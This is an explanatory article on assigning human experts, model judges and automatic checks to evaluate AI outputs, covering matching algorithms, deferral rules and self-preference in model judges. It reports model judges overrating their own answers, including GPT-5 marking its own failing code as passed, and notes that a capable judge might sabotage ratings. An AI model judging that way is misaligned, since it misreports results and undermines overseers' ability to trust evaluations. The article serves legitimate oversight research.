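FairIR solves the linear program with fractions allowed and fixes every x that comes out as 0 or 1. If a paper has at most three fractional reviewers left, the algorithm drops that paper's minimum. Otherwise, it drops the load limits of a reviewer with at most two fractional papers. It repeats these steps until no fractions remain. The total score is at least as high as that of any assignment that obeys all the rules, but a reviewer's load may miss its limits by one paper, and a paper's sum may fall short of T by as much as the highest single score in the data. If scores go up to 1 and T is 0.9, this guarantee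 still allows a paper's sum to be 0.

FairFlow is faster but has no guarantee. It starts with the assignment that has the highest total score, then moves reviewers from papers above the minimum to papers far below it.

Kobren and colleagues compared the methods on data from CVPR, the computer vision conference. The data had 2,623 papers and 1,373 reviewers, and each paper had three reviewers. The scores of a paper's reviewers could add up to at most 3.

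| Method | Lowest sum | Average sum | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total | 0.00 | 2.08 | 47 seconds |
| FairIR | 0.27 | 2.05 | 10 minutes |
| PeerReview4All, first round only | 0.77 | 1.96 | 54 minutes |
| FairFlow | 0.77 | 1.69 | 4 minutes |

Maximising the total score left at least one paper with three reviewers who all scored zero. PeerReview4All avoided this while lowering the average score by about 6%, which seems a good trade-off. Even so, its worst-matched paper had a total of 0.77, or only 0.26 per reviewer on average, and no algorithm can make up for expertise missing from the reviewer pool.

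Fairness rules made almost no difference at a smaller medical-imaging conference with 177 reviewers for 118 papers. Maximizing the total score already gave every paper a summed score of at least 0.90, and the other methods raised that minimum only to between 0.92 and 0.94. But when every reviewer had to take at least two papers, the lowest sum under the total-maximizing method fell to zero and the average fell by a quarter. Because the conference needed 354 reviews, the rule forced every reviewer to do exactly two, whether or not two papers suited them. Developers who promise evaluators a steady supply of work should expect a similar drop in match quality.

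### Which objective suits oversight

In AI oversight, one dangerous output that slips through may matter more than the average quality of thousands of verdicts. That is a reason to use max-min, but max-min protects the worst-matched output, which is often not the most dangerous one. Suppose output 1 in the last example is the antibiotic dose, output 2 is a poem, and the scores are the evaluators' chances of catching a serious fault. Max-min moves A to the poem and halves the chance of catching a fatal overdose.

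Weighting each output by the harm an undetected fault could do gives a better answer. With a weight of 10 for the dose and 1 for the poem, keeping A on the dose gives 10 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.1 = 10.1, while the max-min choice gives 5.5. If the dose were output 2, moving A to it would give the higher total, 5.5 against 2.0. With one evaluator per output, this is still an ordinary linear program. The harm is hard to estimate before anyone has judged the output, so the weights would have to come from the prompt, the setting or an automatic first check.

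A weighted total can still leave a dangerous output with a hopeless evaluator, so high-stakes outputs also need a minimum. Simply adding up catch rates would set it wrongly, since two evaluators who each catch half of all faults do not catch all of them together. If their mistakes are independent, their chances of missing a fault multiply, and logarithms turn this into a sum:

contribution of an evaluator = −ln(1 − catch rate)

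An evaluator who catches 80% of faults contributes 1.61 and one who catches 75% contributes 1.39. Together they reach 3.00, which corresponds to a 5% chance that both miss the fault, or a higher chance if they share blind spots. A developer could therefore use Kobren and colleagues' constraint with T set to 3. PeerReview4All also accepts scores converted this way.

The calculation also assumes that both evaluators can look for the same fault. If the antibiotic answer is entered as a single item, two excellent clinicians could satisfy the rule without anyone checking the Python code. The developer should therefore enter the dose and the code as separate items, each with its own minimum.

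Conferences have to decide on every paper, so when there aren't enough experts they use less qualified reviewers. A developer can often withhold an output instead. If no available team meets the minimum expertise for evaluating an answer about drug dosing, the software should report that and withhold the answer from the user, rather than lower the minimum until a team qualifies.

### Putting a price on preferences

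Some rules are worth following only when they barely worsen the matches. AAAI 2021 treated these as soft constraints, which the software can break by incurring a penalty. Leyton-Brown and colleagues could set the penalties in match-score units because every score lay between 0 and 1. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, the software breaks a rule only if doing so improves the match score by more than 0.1.

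One such rule was meant to give every paper an experienced reviewer. The organisers graded reviewers from 0 to 3, where level 3 required service at three or more relevant conferences or at least ten papers published in them. The program gave an assignment more credit for a higher combined level of reviewers on each paper, up to a total of 4. The cap kept it from concentrating senior reviewers on a few papers. The required minimum was zero, so a shortage of experienced reviewers could not make the problem unsolvable.

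This formula does not quite match its purpose, because two reviewers at level 2, or four at level 1, earn the full reward without anyone at level 3. The published reward is also 4 per level, more than any match score, so if that figure is right, the preference acted almost like a hard constraint.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues reran the assignment as a single phase with four reviewers per paper to measure how the soft constraints affected match scores. The seniority rule lowered the average score by 0.05%. All the soft constraints together, including those that spread reviewers across regions and co-author groups, lowered it by 2.04% and cut the number of papers without a senior reviewer by 56%. Match scores only predict fit, and the study did not test whether the reviews improved. Seniority is a weak sign of a good evaluator, but the rule lowered the score so little that even a small benefit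 would justify it. The organisers also wanted an experienced person in each discussion to help train new reviewers.

An assignment method can also penalize uneven workloads. Charlin and colleagues assigned 1,250 papers to 48 area chairs, with 20 to 30 papers each. Without the penalty, nearly every chair got close to 20 or close to 30. A penalty strong enough to make the loads almost equal reduced the total match score by about 2%.

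The larger drawback at AAAI was computing time. The full program took 52 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for the previous year's simpler method. Assigning two reviewers per paper, fixing those assignments and then assigning two more made the program five times faster and lowered the objective by only 0.02%. The program could also leave a place empty when only worthless matches remained, and the organisers filled those places by hand. An empty place is also useful to a developer because it identifies an output that needs a new kind of evaluator.

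### Two reviews first

Giving every item the same number of reviews wastes effort on easy decisions. AAAI had previously given every paper three reviews, but in 2021 it rejected 2,615 papers (37%) after two, which freed one review per rejected paper for the others. The extra reviews were useful for papers near the borderline, where a paper's average score could vary by up to 2 points on a 10-point scale depending on which three of its reviewers the organisers counted.

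The main danger was rejecting good papers early. Leyton-Brown and colleagues estimated that papers rejected in the first phase would have had a 2.9% chance of acceptance if they had advanced, which implies that about 76 of them would have been accepted. The 2.9% estimate comes from a natural experiment rather than a randomised test. 231 papers advanced regardless of their scores because a first-phase review was missing or its reviewer lacked confidence, and the conference accepted 16 of them.

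That estimate may be too low. The conference accepted only 7% of the 231 papers, against 21% of submissions overall, so they were not typical. Acceptance is also an imperfect test of a paper's merit. Still, early rejection would look like a bad use of reviewers only if the true figure were several times higher.

Scores from the two phases are not directly comparable either. Second-phase reviews were 0.29 points lower on average, and a simulation by Leyton-Brown and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the gap to selection. A mediocre paper that gets two generous first reviews advances and then gets more typical ones, while a paper that gets two harsh first reviews is not reviewed again, so its later scores never enter the average. If second-round evaluators give lower scores, a developer should check for this effect before concluding that they are stricter.

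Most papers are rejected, but most outputs from a good model are sound, so copying AAAI's stopping rule would save few reviews. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs have a serious fault, each evaluator independently misses 20% of these faults, and no evaluator rejects a sound output. If every output gets four reviews, the developer needs 4,000 reviews.

| Stop after two reviews if | Reviews needed | Faulty outputs that nobody rejects |
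|---|---|---|
| Never | 4,000 | 0.08 |
| Both evaluators reject | 3,936 | 0.08 |
| Both evaluators accept | 2,096 | 2 |

Stopping after two acceptances saves nearly half the work, but it lets through 25 times as many faults. That may be fine for poems, but two acceptances should not be enough for drug doses unless the evaluators are much better than these or an independent check supports them.

### When outputs keep arriving

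All of these methods require every item to be known in advance. When a model is in use, its outputs arrive over time, so the software has to reserve some evaluators' time for harder outputs that may come later. AAAI's two phases raised the same problem, since the first could have used up the specialists that a paper needed in the second. The loss was only 0.02% because most papers had plenty of qualified reviewers, but it could be larger in a pool with only one kidney specialist.

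Computer scientists call this online assignment, where "online" means deciding as items arrive. They measure a method by its competitive ratio, which is its result as a share of the best result possible if all the arrivals were known in advance.

A simple method is to give each output to the qualified evaluator who has the largest share of their capacity left. Suppose a nephrologist and a general practitioner can each judge ten outputs today. Ten general medical questions arrive, which either could judge, followed by ten kidney questions, which only the nephrologist could. Giving every output to the most expert person would use all of the nephrologist's capacity on the general questions, so only ten outputs would be judged. The balancing rule splits the general questions evenly, which leaves the nephrologist able to judge five kidney questions, for a total of 15. With perfect foresight, all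 the general questions would go to the general practitioner, and all 20 outputs would be judged.

In whatever order the outputs arrive, this rule achieves a ratio that approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as evaluators' capacities grow. But the guarantee applies only to the number of verdicts, not their importance, so the missing 37% could include every dangerous output. If importance can vary without limit, holding evaluators' time in reserve does not solve the problem either. An evaluator with one free hour may use it on a minor output just before a critical one arrives, or save it for a critical output that never comes.

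Past traffic can help here. A developer can solve the linear program on last week's outputs and calculate how much the weighted total would have risen if each evaluator had been able to take one more. That increase is the price of the evaluator's time. When a new output arrives, the software subtracts the price from each score and picks the highest result. Suppose the nephrologist's price is 0.30 and the general practitioner's is 0.05:

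| Output | Nephrologist | General practitioner | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine dose | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 | General practitioner |
| Dose in kidney failure | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | Nephrologist |

If every result is negative, the evaluators' time is worth more elsewhere, and the software should hold the output or use a less demanding check. The values set on evaluators' time depend on an accurate forecast, so a sudden run of kidney questions would use up the nephrologist's available time unless the software raised its value during the day.

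Crowdsourcing research usually reverses the roles, so that tasks are available from the start and workers arrive over time. Ho and Vaughan (2012), in *Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets*, also do not assume that the software knows each worker's skills. A requester has a fixed set of tasks, each of which can be completed a limited number of times. The algorithm first tries workers on different tasks to estimate their skills, then uses the estimates to assign the remaining work. Ho and Vaughan prove that it is competitive with a method that knows all the skills and arrivals in advance. On data from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, it beat both random assignment and always taking the best immediate match. For AI outputs, the trial stage should use test cases with known answers, so that a poor early match does no harm.

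Assadi, Hsu and Jabbari (2015) add pay to the assignment problem in *Online Assignment of Heterogeneous Tasks in Crowdsourcing Markets*. Each arriving worker names the tasks they can do and a price for each, and the requester tries to get as many tasks as possible done within a budget. Their algorithm has a guarantee for the worst possible order of arrivals, and they prove that no other algorithm could do much better. A different algorithm has a better guarantee when workers arrive in random order. *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2013) reports that adapting assignments as workers arrive improves on a fixed plan when both the workers and the tasks are diverse, as they are for most pools of AI evaluators.

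Outputs that can wait are simpler to assign. If a developer collects them for an hour, the software can solve the ordinary linear program for the whole batch and reserve some specialist time for the next batch. That would work for grading training data or auditing yesterday's conversations, but a doctor who needs an antibiotic dose now can't wait for a batch to fill, so the developer has to keep some qualified people free even when there is other work for them to do.

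## Choosing between human experts, model judges and automatic checks

A developer can keep specialists free for urgent outputs only if most outputs never reach them. This requires a rule for deciding when an automatic verdict is good enough. Under a deferral rule, an automatic judge either settles an output or passes it to a human who is likely to do better. The same reasoning applies when a cheap model judge passes outputs to a stronger one.

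Matching picks the best available evaluator for an output, while deferral decides whether a more expensive evaluator is worth consulting. For example, a nephrologist may be the best match for a thousand answers about dosing but worth consulting on only ten of them.

### When a costlier evaluator is worth calling

Suppose a model judge has already given its verdict at almost no cost. Calling an expert is worthwhile if:

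(model judge's chance of error − expert's chance of error) × cost of a wrong verdict > expert's fee

Suppose, using invented figures, that an expert charges $100 and gets 2% of verdicts wrong on answers like the antibiotic one, where a wrong verdict costs $5,000 on average. If the model judge is wrong 10% of the time, using the expert saves an average of 0.08 × $5,000 = $400, which is more than the fee. If the model judge is wrong only 3% of the time, the saving drops to $50, which doesn't cover the fee. For a poem, where a wrong verdict might cost $10, the expert isn't worth the fee even if the model judge is guessing.

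The expert's error rate matters because an item that is hard for the model judge may be just as hard for the expert. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced learning to defer and contrasted it with rejection learning, in which a system hands off any item it is unsure about. A system that learns to defer also considers the strengths and weaknesses of the person receiving the item. In the paper's experiments, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning at every rate of deferral. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) showed how to train a system to defer using samples of an expert's decisions.

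With several experts, the system compares the expected cost of each:

expected cost = chance of error on this item × cost of a wrong verdict + fee

| Evaluator | Fee | Routine dose | Dose in kidney failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | $0 | 1.0% error, $50 | 10% error, $500 |
| General practitioner | $40 | 0.8% error, $80 | 6% error, $340 |
| Nephrologist | $100 | 0.6% error, $130 | 2% error, $200 |

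The nephrologist is the most accurate evaluator in both columns, but the model judge is the cheapest choice for the routine dose.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) defines the problem this way, with a separate cost for each expert on each item. The router, the software that chooses the expert, is hard to train. Its total cost jumps when it switches an item from one expert to another, so ordinary training methods have no slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and have to prove that doing well on it means doing well on the real cost. With earlier surrogates for several experts, training could miss a faultless router even when one existed among those the software could learn. Mao and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, training with their new surrogates finds it.

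Training the router can also be expensive, because the standard approach needs every expert's answer on every training item. With 1,000 outputs, five experts and $60 per verdict, this would cost $300,000. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) lowers the cost by choosing which experts to ask about each item. Once the router is in use, the developer normally gets only the verdicts they paid for, so they can't tell whether another expert would have done better. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies this setting, and also drops the usual assumption that the system must use an expert's answer unchanged. A developer could similarly adjust the score from a specialist known to be strict.

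Helping a cheaper expert is sometimes better than calling a more expensive one. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and, optionally, a source of advice for that expert. Suppose a programmer's plain-English description of the dosing function lowers a clinician's chance of a wrong verdict from 8% to 3%. If a wrong verdict would cost $5,000, the description is worth up to $250.

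The theory is much more developed than the evidence. For example, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) tests experts with different prices on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Each picture has a known label, so errors are much easier to count than in medical answers.

### Automatic checks first

An automatic check should usually come first, because it costs almost nothing and makes few mistakes about the property it tests. For the antibiotic answer, a program can enter the patient's creatinine in each of the two common units and check that the function returns the same clearance. If it doesn't, the developer can reject the function without paying anyone to read the code.

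Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. A failure shows that something is wrong, provided the test is correct, but a pass covers only the inputs tested. If no test includes an underweight patient, the function can pass every test without having a rule for them.

Automatic checks can also catch a model judge's malformed answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking model at Google DeepMind that judges each sentence 50 times. A program discards answers in the wrong format before the majority vote.

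A computer-checked proof is stronger than a set of tests because it can cover every possible input. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Experts don't need to reread an accepted proof, but they still need to check that it proves the right statement.

The dosing function can be proved to follow its written specification and still be unsafe, for example if the specification leaves out underweight patients. Conventions can cause similar trouble. Lean's standard mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so the Cockcroft-Gault formula returns a value even when someone enters a creatinine of zero, which should have triggered an error. A clinician who reviews a proved function can skip the code but has to read the definitions and assumptions closely.

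### Model judges that pass items on

When no automatic check is conclusive, a model judge can give a verdict and estimate how likely that verdict is to be right. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built such a system for content moderation, where a language model decides whether online content breaks a policy. The choice between trusting the model and calling a person is the same, although the items being judged are not AI outputs.

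A second, much simpler model predicts whether the language model's verdict is correct. It uses the probabilities the language model gave the possible answers, the gap between the top two, the language model's stated confidence, and flags for missing evidence and an unclear policy. Bachar and colleagues report that this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing uncertainty measures. They left out step-by-step reasoning because it made the language model overconfident.

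The flags also help with matching because they show why a case is uncertain. Bachar and colleagues send content with missing evidence to senior reviewers and use unclear cases to improve the policy. For the antibiotic answer, missing evidence might mean asking the doctor for a recent creatinine value, while an unclear criterion should go back to the specialist who wrote it.

Their published cost formula needs correcting before reuse because it counts the benefit of each caught error twice, once by leaving out the error's cost and once by subtracting that cost from the total. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. At that ratio, if reviewers are always right, any verdict with at least a 36% chance of being correct should be accepted without review. The double counting raises this threshold to 68%, which sends too many items to people. With a $100 review and a $5,000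 error, the correct threshold is 98%.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, start with cheap model judges and use stronger ones only when the cheap ones' confidence is low. The developer chooses a minimum rate of agreement with people, and the method guarantees it statistically by leaving some items undecided. On one set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while deciding almost 80% of the items. The developer still has to decide how to handle the remaining fifth, which are likely to be the hardest.

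A stronger model may be a good second evaluator, but its confidence won't always show when a person is needed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests an inexpensive judge that gives a verdict and probabilities but no written reasons, and passes uncertain items to a stronger model. The cheap judge and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 items from JudgeBench, a benchmark for model judges, and human adjudicators sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with the cheap judge on one. On prose without a reference answer, however, every model judge in the study performed close to chance but was still confident. A rule based on confidence would have accepted those verdicts, so a developer has to find such categories in advance and send them to people however confident the judge is.

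### How closely model judges match experts

Model judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, at least when an expert has already written the criteria. In Akyürek and colleagues' tests on law and finance, kappa was about 0.6 both between experts and between experts and the best model judge. The model judge was slightly ahead on kappa and the experts were slightly ahead on macro F1 (0.813 against 0.802), but neither difference is good evidence that one kind of evaluator is better. Akyürek and colleagues chose the judge with the second-highest kappa because it was cheaper.

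A model's results on one task may not carry over to another in the same field. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' labels with experts' labels in finance, law and biomedicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the experts on 86.5% of items in one legal dataset and 47.0% in another. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap between the two datasets is still a reason to test a model judge on the exact task it will do, rather than on legal tasks in general.

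Perfect agreement with experts would not prove that a model judge is correct. Two clinicians and a model judge could all overlook the missing unit conversion and approve the antibiotic answer. If the model judge flagged the error, its agreement with the clinicians would fall.

The rate at which experts disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. If half of the criteria are met, a kappa of 0.6 means that two experts agree on 80% of all the criteria. If every criterion has a correct yes-or-no answer, one of the two must be wrong on each of the other 20%, so they are wrong at least 10% of the time on average. Their error rate could be far higher, because they can also agree on a wrong answer.

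Developers can correct a benchmark score for a judge's errors if they have measured its two rates on outputs with known answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems treat model verdicts as the truth or make only rough corrections, and builds the error rates into the estimate instead. The simplest version of such a correction is:

true share of sound outputs = (share accepted − share of faulty outputs accepted) ÷ (share of sound outputs accepted − share of faulty outputs accepted)

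If a judge accepts 95% of sound outputs and 20% of faulty ones, and accepts 86% overall, the true share of sound outputs is (0.86 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or 88%. This corrects the model's overall score but doesn't identify which accepted outputs are faulty.

### A test for replacing people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators, the people who label or score items. It works like this:

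1. At least three people and the model judge the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. Leave one person out. On each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost.
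5. Repeat for every person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

A large allowance can let the model pass even when the person did better. If the model's share is 75% and the person's is 85%, an allowance of 20 points means the model has to beat only 65%, so it can pass with enough items. Calderon and colleagues use 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, because experts are more expensive. For drug doses this order should be reversed, because the work that needs experts is often the work where mistakes do the most harm. The allowance should reflect the harm from errors as well as the cost of labour.

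On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. The six included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer models might pass more often. On pictures of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so a model may be able to replace people on some criteria but not others.

The test assumes that nobody has the correct answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge under their test copies the annotators' majority vote. A judge that finds a fault most annotators missed scores worse. The test is therefore better suited to labelling opinions or tone than to finding errors. A developer who has cases with known answers would do better to keep the procedure but compare both the model and the person with those answers.

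### Combining people's and models' judgments

A model that is better than people on average can still make mistakes that people would catch, so Jain and colleagues argue that developers should combine human and model raters. They add that people are needed to confirm that AI systems act in line with human values, and that a sufficiently capable model judge might sabotage its ratings. A good model could predict most of people's verdicts about values, so people wouldn't have to rate every output, but someone would have to check the predictions.

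They tested the idea on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, which raters had to classify as accurate or inaccurate. The model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that matched its own majority answer. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the system used the majority vote of human raters instead. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences. Accuracy on the whole set was 80.6% for people alone, 87.7% for the model alone and 89.3% for the combined system.

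The human raters' accuracy rose to 91.3% when they could see search results and quotations the model had found. Also showing them the model's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A developer who wants an independent check should therefore show raters the evidence without the model's conclusion.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Some of the raters who saw the evidence had also done the task before. In a later round with more practised raters, the combination reached 90.3% without assistance for the raters, and showing them the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

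Two follow-ups, also with Rishub Jain as corresponding author, found less benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 human judgments on 3,957 items, including harmful actions by AI agents and attempts to deceive. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a perfect router, which would pick the correct answer whenever either the people or the model had it.

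| Study | Model alone | People alone | Combined | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | 0.3 points below the better of the two, on average | 78.0% |

The average for Shi and colleagues covers 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help. It favors the routers because it uses the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination.

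On 12.7% of items in Shi and colleagues' data, people were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. The routers failed because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which items these were. Correct answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where chance is 50%.

A judge's confidence can be well calibrated without showing developers which items to send to a person. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so a judge that reports 70% confidence on every item and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same on the items it gets wrong as on those it gets right. Developers should therefore choose a confidence measure by how well it separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

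Help from a model also made people's errors more like the model's. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. The comparison was not randomised, but it fits the DeepMind finding that people rely too heavily on a model's conclusions.

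All three studies recruited raters online rather than hiring specialists in each subject. A nephrologist may correct far more of a model's dosing errors than an online rater would, so the small gains in these studies are not a good estimate of what experts could add. But the nephrologist would still never see the wrong verdicts that the model judge was confident about. A developer can look for these errors by sending people a small random share of the confident verdicts.

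### Splitting an output by criterion

A developer can also make a separate deferral decision for each aspect of an output. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes POLLUX, a benchmark for Russian-language models with 2,100 prompts and 66 criteria. Some criteria apply to every text, and others only to a field such as law or a task such as translation. Subjective criteria record a reader's general impression. POLLUX has ten expert panels, covering areas such as code, science and literary writing, and a crowd panel, so a developer can send subjective criteria to the crowd and specialist criteria to the relevant experts.

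The split seems useful because the highest correlation between scores on any two criteria was only 0.13. A good score on one criterion therefore does little to predict the others, and a developer can't assume that a well-written dosing answer contains the right dose.

For the antibiotic answer, suppose the function has passed its automatic tests and a model judge has assessed every part. With invented error rates and costs, the deferral rule gives these results:

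| Part | Model judge's error | Person's error | Cost of a wrong verdict | Saving | Fee | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4% | 1% (programmer) | $5,000 | $150 | $60 | Programmer |
| Dosing rule | 10% | 2% (nephrologist) | $5,000 | $400 | $100 | Nephrologist |
| Wording | 15% | 10% (crowd worker) | $20 | $1 | $2 | Model judge |

The model judge is least accurate on wording, but wording is the only part it still decides, because mistakes there cost little. The case for hiring the programmer is weaker. If the model reuses a function that a programmer approved last week, the model judge's error rate on the code might fall to 1.5%. Hiring the programmer would then save only $25, which is less than the fee.

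Ambiguous wording can change the dose a patient gets. If the answer says "give half the dose every 24 hours" and a reader could take that to mean either half the normal dose or half of the reduced one, wrongly judging the wording clear could do as much harm as missing a wrong number. The rubric should therefore put dose instructions under the dosing rule and send them to the nephrologist, while the model judge decides whether the rest of the explanation is clear.

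## Conflicts of interest

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when a tie gives them a stake in the verdict, however they behave. A nephrologist who judges the antibiotic answer and also earns consulting fees from the company that built the model has a conflict even if their verdict is fair. A nephrologist who marks down every long answer is biased but has no stake. One who has published on antibiotic doses in kidney failure is close to the subject, which may make them stricter, but they gain nothing from either verdict. A conflict also differs from collusion, which requires an agreement.

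The most qualified reviewers often have the most conflicts of interest, because becoming an expert also creates ties to others in the field. Researchers learn a narrow subject from a supervisor, write papers with the few others who know it, and compete with them for jobs and grants. This is why excluding reviewers closely linked to applicants would have slightly lowered the quality of the research the NIH funded.

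### The rules at AAAI 2021

Leyton-Brown and colleagues considered barring reviewers from the papers of everyone they had ever written with. They decided this was too strict, because it would separate people who had not worked together for years. Instead, they counted a conflict if the reviewer and any author of the paper:

- had submitted another paper together to the same conference
- had published a paper together in the previous five years
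- had published more than six papers together at any time

They also counted a conflict if an author had probably supervised the reviewer, or if the same person had probably supervised both. The software treated A as B's supervisor if A had started publishing at least five years before B, had at least ten more papers than B, and had co-written at least three of B's first ten. A senior colleague who helped with three early papers would also meet these criteria, but the organisers could tolerate such mistakes, as they could with their bid filters.

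### False declarations

A false declaration of conflict removes a reviewer just as a true one does. Authors can use false declarations to avoid experts who would see their paper's flaws, or to steer it towards a friend. Suppose 12 reviewers are equally suitable for a paper that needs two, and one of them is the author's friend. The friend has a 17% chance of getting the paper. If the author declares conflicts with nine of the others, the chance rises to 67%.

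The AAAI organisers checked by hand anyone who did one of the following:

- listed eight or more email domains as affiliations
- declared conflicts with 15 or more people who were not co-authors
- declared ten or more conflicts that the other person had not declared in return

They deleted declarations that the person's public profile did not justify. One user had listed 35 domains, and another had declared 57 one-sided conflicts.

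The organisers chose these thresholds to catch only extreme behaviour, so the author with nine false declarations would have passed. Nine exclusions hardly matter when a paper has over a thousand possible reviewers, but they matter a lot in a small field. A limit on the share of qualified reviewers an author can exclude would work better in small fields than a fixed number.

### Model judges and their own answers

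Developers often use a model to judge its own outputs. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each summarise news articles and compare its own summaries with those written by other models and people. If two models agreed about which of their summaries was better, each model's confidence in its own summary would add up to 1. The sum was more than 1 for every pair, so at least one model in each pair was overrating its own work.

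GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the versions that recognised it more accurately also preferred it more strongly. The researchers ruled out some other explanations but acknowledged that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

Newer models also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising US doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. The main measure was:

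self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The difference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because all the judges rank the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased merely for writing well.

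This measure can understate the bias of the strongest model. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one position, and it raised them by 0.97.

Hiding the authors' names does little to prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. Scores can also hide self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 5-point scale than the other judges did, which may be because it was a strict scorer, yet it ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

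Objective criteria do not remove the effect either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark the test as passed if it had written the code itself as if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 judged 97% of test results correctly, so it must rarely have made this mistake with other models' code, which helps explain the large ratio. On a set of simple writing instructions, only two of 12 judges showed a statistically significant preference for their own work.

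On the medical benchmark HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which could easily change their ranking. The effect was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. HealthBench has no answer key for these verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five model judges as the reference.

Some AI judges underrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90%, relative to other judges, on a benchmark of difficult questions. A developer therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score for itself.

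### When the preference is deserved

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematical, factual and programming questions with known answers, and looked at pairs in which only one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time.

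Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose a model is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and chooses its own answer in 940 of those, and also in 34 of the 40 pairs where it is wrong. Its choice of its own answer would be correct in 940 of 974 cases, but it would miss most of its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that letting models reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this harmful preference.

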